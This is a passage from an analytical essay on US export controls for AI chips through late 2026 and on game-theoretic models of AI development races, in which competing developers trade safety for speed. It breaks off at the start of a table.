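The Biden administration's last large step was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export AI chips to almost every country. Eighteen allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries would have had a quota, and China and other countries under an arms embargo would have remained shut out. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* says the official aim was to balance keeping America's technological lead with protecting the country from people who might use AI for weapons, cyberattacks or human rights abuses.

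The Diffusion Rule also created a control on models, numbered 4E091. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, unless the developer had already published them. This addressed a gap in the chip rules, since a country that obtains a trained model does not need the chips to train it.

Companies were to start complying with the AI diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But BIS did not repeal the rule, which remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

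The pause confused exporters because the Diffusion Rule had moved some older requirements to a new place in the regulations, and some companies seem to have concluded that BIS had suspended these too. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance to correct this mistake. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* explains that the 2023 headquarters test had remained in force, including for Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. BIS pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations, but it let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

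### The H20, stopped and released

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia said officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, so for Nvidia it closed the gap that TPP had left. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all, and in August President Trump said the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

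Neither decision altered the published thresholds. The H20 was below every limit throughout, both when Nvidia could sell it to China and when it could not. The government reversed its control on the H20, the best AI chip that Nvidia could then sell to China, after about three months. This is a problem for the safety argument, which depends on a lead that a developer can count on when it decides to slow down.

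### Why an H200 can go to China and a B200 cannot

The next relaxation covered much stronger chips. The law firm Pillsbury reports that on 8 December 2025 Trump announced he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee. BIS implemented this in January with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had applied a presumption of denial to such chips, meaning that it would refuse an application unless given a strong reason to approve it. It now decides case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

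The table applies these limits to some well-known chips, using their makers' published speeds. The last column gives the number of chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Below both January 2026 limits? | Chips in 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | yes | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | yes | about 760 |
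| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | yes | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes | about 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | no | about 330 |

The H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, is well within both limits. The B200 exceeds both and still faces a presumption of denial. The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, so BIS probably set that limit to fit the two chips Trump had named.

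An applicant must meet a long list of conditions. It must show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves. The buyer can't be a military user and must check the identity of anyone who uses the chips remotely. For each chip model, the total computing power shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of almost eight billion.

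The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip from Taiwan would have to enter the US before going on to China. This is presumably how the government can collect its fee. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule was accompanied by an increase in US tariffs on chips, which uses the same performance thresholds.

BIS justified the change by citing the need to maintain America's technological superiority and "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It explained how the conditions protect that lead, for example by keeping China's capacity below America's, but not how selling China better chips adds to it. Those who favour sales commonly argue that Chinese developers who depend on American chips will buy less from Huawei. That benefit would be commercial and long-term, so it would do little to help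 a careful developer who needs a rival to have fewer chips now.

### Remote access before November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a B200 could legally rent one in another country. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

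This was a reasonable reading of a law about shipping goods, since a rented chip stays where it is, but it left a large gap. A developer can train a model as well on rented chips as on its own, provided that the rental agreement lasts and the developer can trust the chips' owner with its data.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS put *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on display on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

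The rule requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another D:5 country. It doesn't treat renting itself as an export. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. The requirement also applies later, if a data centre that bought its chips for other customers starts to serve Chinese ones above the threshold. A foreign product with only a small amount of American content is usually outside the controls, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exception does not apply here.

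Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs typically achieve about 40% of a chip's top speed, which would be 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, a three-month run would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 2% of the 10²⁶ at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. Reaching 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. Nobody could train a frontier model in a useful time with computing power below the threshold.

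The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several linked by shared networks to work as one. A Chinese developer might therefore rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected centres without anyone needing a licence. It could not easily combine them for one training run, but it could use them to serve customers or to run separate research experiments, which take more of a developer's compute than final training runs do. BIS could still close this gap, since Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up linked centres before the deadline of 19 January 2027.

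BIS will also consider applications above the threshold case by case when a foreign company wants to rent chips to a Chinese one. Its policy on ownership is stricter. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese company that wants to own chips in a data centre abroad faces a presumption of denial, even if the chips are only H200s.

Data centres that provided such services before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators who plan to buy more American chips, as most presumably do. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal "significant but contestable", and operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 would want to contest them.

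The controls exempt commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can also train language models, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on how well the operator knows what its customers are doing.

The rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be re-exported to China. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore still build a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it can't rent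 more than the threshold to Chinese companies without the other licence. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licence rules.

BIS presumes that an advanced processor is an AI chip, and it has narrowed the ways chip manufacturers can overcome that presumption, depending on where the processor's designer is located or headquartered. This will make it harder for a company in a restricted country to have an AI chip made in Taiwan or South Korea by describing it as something else.

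BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the classification number for model weights. The regulations now restrict a Chinese company's access to the chips that train a model but no longer list the finished model as controlled technology. Some restrictions on weights remain as conditions on chip sales. For example, if a Chinese buyer of H200s rents them out, the January 2026 rule requires an assurance that weights trained on them will not go to undisclosed users without permission.

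Chinese companies can also still use chips inside the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags* that these companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export, so export controls on chips do not cover it.

### Bills before Congress

Congress could close that gap by changing the law under which BIS acts. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips wherever they are, so it would not have to rely on what a supplier knew when it shipped them. Introl's *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers*, a blog post from a data-centre contractor, reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill extending the controls to cloud computing by 369 votes to 22. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines, which matters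 because some of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. Neither bill had become law by 4 December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed both as upcoming legislation.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, deals with smuggling. It would require AI chips to be able to verify their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS if a chip turned up somewhere it should not be. A chip might verify its location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since the delay puts an upper limit on its distance from each server. This would help BIS find a chip that had moved from Malaysia to China, but it would not help against a Chinese customer who remotely and legally uses a chip outside China.

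Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to start again in the new Congress.

### AGI, racing and safety in the official reasons

The officially stated reasons for the controls are about military power, weapons, spying, human rights and American leadership. They do not include the danger of losing control of AI or the need for time to make it safe. In the November 2026 rule, BIS lists more effective weapons, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation among its concerns.

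The term "super intelligence" appears throughout that rule only because an executive order now requires it in place of "artificial intelligence". BIS applies it to ordinary AI chips and models, and the new term does not mean the government has adopted a theory about who will build AGI first. The word "safety" appears only once in the January 2026 rule, in an explanation that testing laboratories check whether products meet quality and safety standards.

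Politicians do talk of a race. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" and keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". The second phrase expresses a worry about what China would do with AI that works.

The Diffusion Rule came closest to addressing the risk from dangerous models. BIS wrote of the "responsible diffusion and use of AI" and considered some models hazardous enough to require a licence for their weights. But BIS was worried that a hostile country or criminal might obtain a model and misuse it. It did not ask whether the developer had tested the model properly or could keep it under control.

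The rules do not mention AI safety. They may still improve it, since a policy can have useful effects that nobody intended, but they do not reward developers for being careful. The government could in principle require a Chinese buyer, as a condition of a licence, to test its models for dangerous behaviour or let inspectors see how it trains them. The January 2026 rule sets out nine certifications for buyers and sellers of H200-class chips. These cover supply, performance, security, military use and remote customers, but not how carefully the buyer develops AI. An American company building in Malaysia likewise keeps its exemption however little safety work it does.

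## The first mathematical model of a race that rewards cutting safety

Since the chip rules do not reward careful developers, they can improve safety only by creating a lead, and only if the leading developer uses it to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a mathematical model to show when a leader would do so. Unlike the invented example above, which assumed that one side was careful, the model gives all developers the same preferences, and each decides how careful to be by weighing the risk of disaster against the risk of losing.

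Researchers still build on the model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call it foundational, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

### Teams, scores and payoffs

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and each chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the outcome.

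In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret capability as how fast a firm's talent, money and other resources would let it develop AI if it took no precautions. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so a one-point lead in capability is just large enough to offset it. When µ is large, the teams differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins, but when µ is small, cutting corners decides the race.

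A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures how bad a team thinks losing to a safe rival would be, relative to a disaster, when both are compared with winning. A team that thinks a disaster would be twenty times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.05, however much it dislikes its rival, so greater fear of disaster lowers e just as friendship does. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

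They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own level of safety. Real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

### When nobody knows any team's capability

In one version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

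The teams all have the same information, so in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the team gains ε × es/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work, by ε. So it loses ε/n.

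In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. With e = 1 and µ = 1.5, two teams choose a safety of 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. Five teams choose 0.3 and the risk is 70%. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous, while the gain from cutting corners is the same as before.

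### When each team knows only its own capability

If each team knows its own capability, x, it can adjust its safety accordingly, so the equilibrium is a rule s(x) that every team follows. More capable teams still get higher scores under this rule, so a team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

A team that lowers its safety by ε overtakes rivals slightly more capable than itself. Scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the slope of the rule, so the team overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) above it. This raises its chance of winning by

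ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′(x))µⁿ⁻¹]

and each extra win is worth es(x), as before. The cost is ε times the probability that it would have won anyway, (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling gives

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x))

To solve this, try a straight line, s(x) = kx. Then ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1), and the rule is

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. The overall risk is the average of 1 − s over the possible capabilities of the winner. As long as µ is below en − e + 1, it equals 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].

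With e = 1 and µ = 1.5, each of two teams sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages 1, so the risk is 50%. With five teams, each sets its safety at a fifth of its capability, the winner's capability averages 1.25, and the risk is 75%.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, but how safely it can do so depends on the team just behind it. Call their difference in capability Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, which would give the runner-up a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It is indifferent between the two when

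s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

The leader can be this safe without provoking the runner-up to overtake it, and if Δ is larger than e it can be completely safe.

If the lead (Δ) is 0.3 and the enmity (e) is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. To win, the runner-up would have to set its own safety below 0.3, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.3. Losing gives it 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it stays behind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recovers the same result as a special case of a broader model and gives the runner-up's equilibrium safety as (1 − e)Δ/e. In this example that is 0.3, half the leader's safety. At e = 1, the runner-up takes no precautions and the leader's safety is only as large as its lead.

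To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues averaged 1 − s over all the possible gaps. When µ is at least e, the result is

1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ]

With e = 1 and µ = 1.5, this is 52% for two teams and 75% for five. The number of teams matters even though the leader responds only to the runner-up, because the top two are usually closer together in a larger field. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1), or 0.5 with two teams and 0.25 with five.

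### Why more information can raise the danger

The table gives the risk of disaster for µ = 1.5, with two further rows for a lower enmity.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information. A team that knows nothing must choose one level of safety for every position it might be in, including a comfortable lead, where cutting safety would endanger its own victory. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety. At e = 1, a team with private information chooses a safety level of x/n and a team with no information chooses µ/n, so only a team of the highest possible capability is as careful with private information as every team would be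 without it.

Public information creates a different danger, a close race. A strong team that cannot see its rivals is fairly careful because it will probably win, but if it can see a rival just behind, it has to cut its precautions however strong it is. The danger matters most when µ is large. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 4, the risk is zero with no information, 8% with private information and 23% with public information. Under private information, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, and the probability of that shrinks as 1/µⁿ, while under public information the top two teams only need to be close, which has a probability that shrinks as 1/µ.

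At lower enmity, the order of the last two columns can reverse, as in the bottom two rows. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads decide the race. So the model doesn't show that AI developers should always hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

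Neither information case quite describes the developers of 2026. Anyone can compare the models they sell, but they also hold back stronger ones. The result about ignorance has little practical use anyway, since teams can hardly unlearn how capable they are.

More teams usually mean more danger, but when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, adding teams makes a weak, reckless one less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues still thought the most helpful way to change the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. They also recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and favouring lines of research in which recklessness gains little.

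### Applying the model to chip controls

Armstrong and colleagues did not discuss export controls, so the application here extends their model. It uses the public case because the other two formulas assume that all teams draw their capabilities from the same range, and controls on one side would break that assumption.

Suppose an American developer leads a Chinese one by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. A chip control slows the Chinese developer and widens the lead to 0.4. If enmity stays the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the risk halves to 20%. But if the control also raises enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50%, higher than before the control. The two effects cancel when enmity reaches 0.67. Safety depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so a lead that is a third larger helps only if enmity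 grows by less than a third.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same level of enmity, e, but the runner-up's enmity is what limits the leader's safety, because the limit depends on whether the runner-up would rather overtake or lose. If an American team led, its caution would therefore depend much more on how badly Beijing would take an American success than on how Washington feels about China. This is a problem for export controls, because they seem more likely to worsen Beijing's attitude than Washington's.

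Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high. The states may already be rivals, or the technology may give its owner such a large advantage that losing would be dangerous. Chip controls could plausibly affect both, by worsening relations and by showing that Washington thinks advanced AI is important enough to withhold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that racing by one side makes the other more likely to race, which also suggests that controls could raise enmity. But none of this shows how much e would rise, and the answer depends entirely on that amount.

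The model implies that the Chinese developer should welcome the control if enmity does not rise. The runner-up's payoff is (1 − e)Δ/e, which rises from 0.3 to 0.4 when the control widens the gap, because the developer was going to lose anyway and now loses to a safer winner. Beijing would probably not agree, since a real government would not accept that it was certain to lose and would want the chips for many other purposes.

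Real leads are measured in months, and converting them into Δ requires knowing how much extra time complete safety would take. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping evasion of export controls and the copying of American models through their outputs. If complete safety took four extra years, a 12-month lead would give a Δ of 0.25 and a 24-month lead a Δ of 0.5. If it took six extra months, either lead would be enough for complete safety even at the highest enmity. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so it is unclear whether a lead of this size would be enough.

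To reduce the risk, a control also has to slow the right developer. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The leader's safety depends on its lead of 0.3 over the runner-up. A control that cuts the third developer from 0.8 to 0.2 changes neither that lead nor the risk. If the control instead cuts the runner-up from 0.9 to 0.5, the lead grows only to 0.4, because the developer at 0.8 moves into second place. If measurement shows that the top two are both American, slowing a Chinese developer in third place does not make the race safer in this model.

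However, that conclusion depends on equal enmity. If enmities differ, the rival with the smallest ratio of gap to enmity limits the leader's safety, and that rival may not be the closest. An American runner-up that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.3 would allow the leader to be completely safe. A Chinese developer that is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.8 would limit the leader's safety to 0.5, so controls that slowed the Chinese developer would help even though it is in third place. Someone who thinks American companies fear China much more than they fear each other could defend the controls on these grounds, but would also have to explain why the controls do not increase enmity.

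Policies can also lower e, the enmity between firms, directly. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge by AI firms to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. In the original race, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, if each firm pledges half its winnings to causes it values at 80% of keeping the money, the effective enmity falls to about 0.28. The leader can then be completely safe, and its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9 despite the donation. However, the pledge needs a prize that firms can divide, and a military advantage is much harder to share than profits.

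### What the model leaves out

Every team in the model has the same preferences and takes more risk only because of its position in the race, so no developer is careless in the sense that matters to the case for chip controls. If the Chinese and American developers swapped places, the risk would stay the same, and a Chinese control that held back American companies would work just as well. The model supports the claim that a large lead makes a leader safer, but it can't show that it is better for one country to lead than another.

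The model also assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once and that the race ends when one team wins the only prize. Real developers sell a series of AI systems, learn from accidents and can become more careful if they find that their work is dangerous. They may also build their own AGI after losing the race.

Readers made similar objections in *A model of AI development*, a forum discussion of the report's release. One wanted the model to have several rounds, in which each team's decisions would reveal something about its abilities. Another complained that the model includes the savings from skimping on safety but leaves out the damage to a company's reputation, and noted that car makers fit air bags partly because customers want them. This criticism is fair for products whose failures customers can see and survive, but it is weaker for a single disaster that harms everyone,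 because no customers would be left to punish the company.

In the model, the highest score always wins, and a wider gap never makes the leader less safe. Later models differ on both points. Emery-Xu and colleagues let a weaker team win by chance, and they describe earlier work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high. In the abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Armstrong and colleagues say that the practical lessons depend on whether the results persist in more realistic models.

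The 2013 model's most important omission for chip controls is compute. The model assigns each team's capability at random, and nothing the team does can change it. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this assumption, arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets much. That argument does not fit AI well, given how fast Anthropic's spending on computing has grown. A developer short of chips could buy more, find more efficient methods, or take chips away from safety research. Taking chips from safety research would make it less careful even if its enmity stayed the same. In the 2013 model, a chip control changes Δ only if the modeller assumes it does, whereas *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines how the price of compute affects what competing developers spend on safety.

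## Later models: shared disaster, hidden progress and unequal computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* contains the formal model closest to the subject of chip controls. In it, developers buy compute and decide how much of it to use for safety. Later models leave out the price of compute but add other features that matter for the controls: a disaster that hurts winners and losers alike, progress that a developer can hide, and a laggard that may still win by luck. Their results differ on whether a larger lead makes any developer more careful.

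### When compute gets more expensive

Each developer in the compute model divides what it buys between two uses:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety odds = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

The safety odds are the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so 9 to 1 means a 90% chance that it doesn't. B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while β and α measure how fast the results grow with compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and everyone loses if somebody does.

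Suppose compute becomes so expensive that two identical developers each use a quarter as much, split between speed and safety work as before. Both do less safety work, but they also build weaker systems that are easier to make safe. With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, safety odds of 9 to 1 improve to about 12.7 to 1, and each developer's risk of causing a disaster falls from 10% to 7%. With θ at 0.5, the odds worsen to 6.4 to 1 and the risk rises to 14%. In general, multiplying all compute by c multiplies the safety odds by c^(α − θβ), so less compute improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Real developers would also change how they split their compute, but the same condition holds in the Nash equilibria that the paper computes.

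An export control raises the price of compute for one side only. In this model, that is equivalent to raising the price for everyone and then giving the unrestricted side a discount back to the old price. A discount large enough to put all competitors out of contention brings the risk of disaster close to zero, because the favoured developer no longer needs its compute for speed and can invest heavily in safety. Unless θ is low, however, lowering the price for one developer at first makes disaster more likely, and it reduces the risk only when the price gap is large.

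American developers are presumably more productive than Chinese ones. In the model, whether it is better to favour the more productive side depends on θ. If θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, favouring that side is worse than favouring its rival, because both sides were willing to spend on safety and a wider gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners. If θ is high, favouring the more productive side is better, because that side then feels less pressure. But when θ was very high in the computed example, the safest policy was to give no discount to anyone.

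Favouring the more careful developer can also reduce safety. If that developer is careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve, giving it a discount is better when its rival is overconfident enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. When their beliefs differ only a little, the discount often reduces safety. If the developer is careful because it considers a disaster worse than its rival does, favouring the rival is safer for many parameter values. In one example, the careful developer considered a disaster twice as bad as its rival did, and favouring the rival was safer at every value of θ. Unlike a careful developer, a reckless one cuts safety sharply to keep up when it falls behind.

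This result is the hardest in the literature to reconcile with the safety case for chip controls, because the controls are supposed to favour the careful side. However, the paper's claims rest on a finite set of computed cases, not a general proof, and other cases with the same definition of carefulness give the opposite answer.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), competing firms also divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster when AGI arrives reverses at a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI below that size, but above it they race even though they expect to lose. Applied to chips, the model suggests that general scarcity would delay AGI but might raise or lower the risk when it arrives.

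### Why fear of disaster may not slow a race

In these models, developers weigh the harm a disaster would cause when they decide how much to spend on safety. In other models, the question is whether fear of disaster is strong enough to stop a race.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a population of developers who race in pairs over many rounds and tend to copy whatever has worked for others. Safe developers move at speed 1. Unsafe ones move at a higher speed, s, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained. A third type starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move.

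When the final prize is large and near, two unsafe developers reach it s times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, or p is greater than 1 − 1/s. An individual developer is more tempted to be unsafe, because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. Over the two cases, the unsafe developer wins three times as much, so safe behaviour spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, or p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

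If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but the population becomes unsafe anyway. With a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe developers dominate short races, but safe developers and copiers do better in long ones, where the gains along the way matter more than the distant prize. The short race is presumably the relevant case for anyone who expects AGI within a few years.

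Han and colleagues did not include compute, but their model could represent a chip control as a lower speed for one side. If carelessness multiplies a developer's speed by 1.5 (s = 1.5), a careless rival would still beat a careful leader unless the control held the rival's basic speed below two thirds of the leader's. A control that slowed the rival by a fifth would leave it moving at 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the leader's speed.

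Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to deploy AGI, even an enormous disaster has no deterrent effect if it would hit both sides equally. Two players each decide whether to deploy first. An aligned AGI is worth V to the one that does, and nothing to the other. Deployment costs I, the AGI is aligned with probability π, and a misaligned one costs each player D. The payoffs are:

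deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines and cancels out when a player compares them. The player therefore deploys if V exceeds I/π, but expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. With π at 80%, I at 1 and D at 20, a player deploys once AGI is worth 1.25, although it should expect a loss until AGI is worth 6.25. If D rises to 100, the second threshold rises to 26.25 and the first stays at 1.25.

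The incentive to deploy first is stronger if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose both believe that their own AGI has a 90% chance of being aligned and their rival's only 80%. To each side, deploying first then seems to reduce the expected disaster by a tenth of D. If D is 20, this reduction is worth 2, which is more than the cost of deployment, so each side would deploy even without a prize. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It gives both sides a safety argument for being first, and it grows with the size of the disaster they fear.

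The cancellation depends on the other player deploying immediately, and just as dangerously, if one player waits. Suppose instead that when a player waits, there is a probability q that nobody deploys. That player then deploys only if V exceeds (I + q(1 − π)D)/π. With q at 50%, this threshold rises from 3.75 when D is 20 to 13.75 when D is 100. A larger potential disaster therefore deters a player who thinks that waiting might prevent it.

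A similar difference explains why *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their game, two identical players choose whether to cooperate on safe development. By Tan's account, they found that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, since the RAND game takes place before the race starts and his own takes place during it. But timing matters mainly because it changes what a player can expect from waiting, and even late in a race, a rival without enough chips can't deploy immediately.

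Chip controls could therefore make an American leader more cautious by raising q. Tan similarly argues that a leader can put safety first if monitoring lets it verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. The restricted side gets no such reassurance, since the leader still has its chips. Expensive chips raise the restricted side's cost of deployment, I, but doubling that cost in the example raises its threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5, still far below 6.25. Tan also expects a laggard that sees the leader close to success to rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. He would pair monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In the numerical example, the loser would need about 44% of the prize to close the suicide region.

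### A frontrunner and a laggard, in numbers

Roussel and colleagues give the leader and the laggard different incentives, so their model is well suited to testing a control that widens the gap. Each side can race or pause. If a side that races wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk but costs 0.15 in capability. ("Pausing" is a slightly misleading word, because a side that pauses can still win. It is closer to slow and perfectly safe development.)

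If both sides make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the amount of technological uncertainty. The examples below use σ = 0.1 and assume that the winner takes everything. If only the leader pauses, its effective lead shrinks by 0.15, and if only the laggard pauses, it grows by 0.15.

Each side's choice depends on C, the harm from a disaster relative to the value of winning safely. Let Q be the other side's chance of winning when both make the same choice. With these numbers, a side joins a pause if C is above 5.18Q − 1, and it pauses even while the other side races if C is above 19.7Q − 1. The table shows these thresholds at different gaps.

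| Gap | Leader's chance of winning | Leader pauses if laggard does | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader does | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
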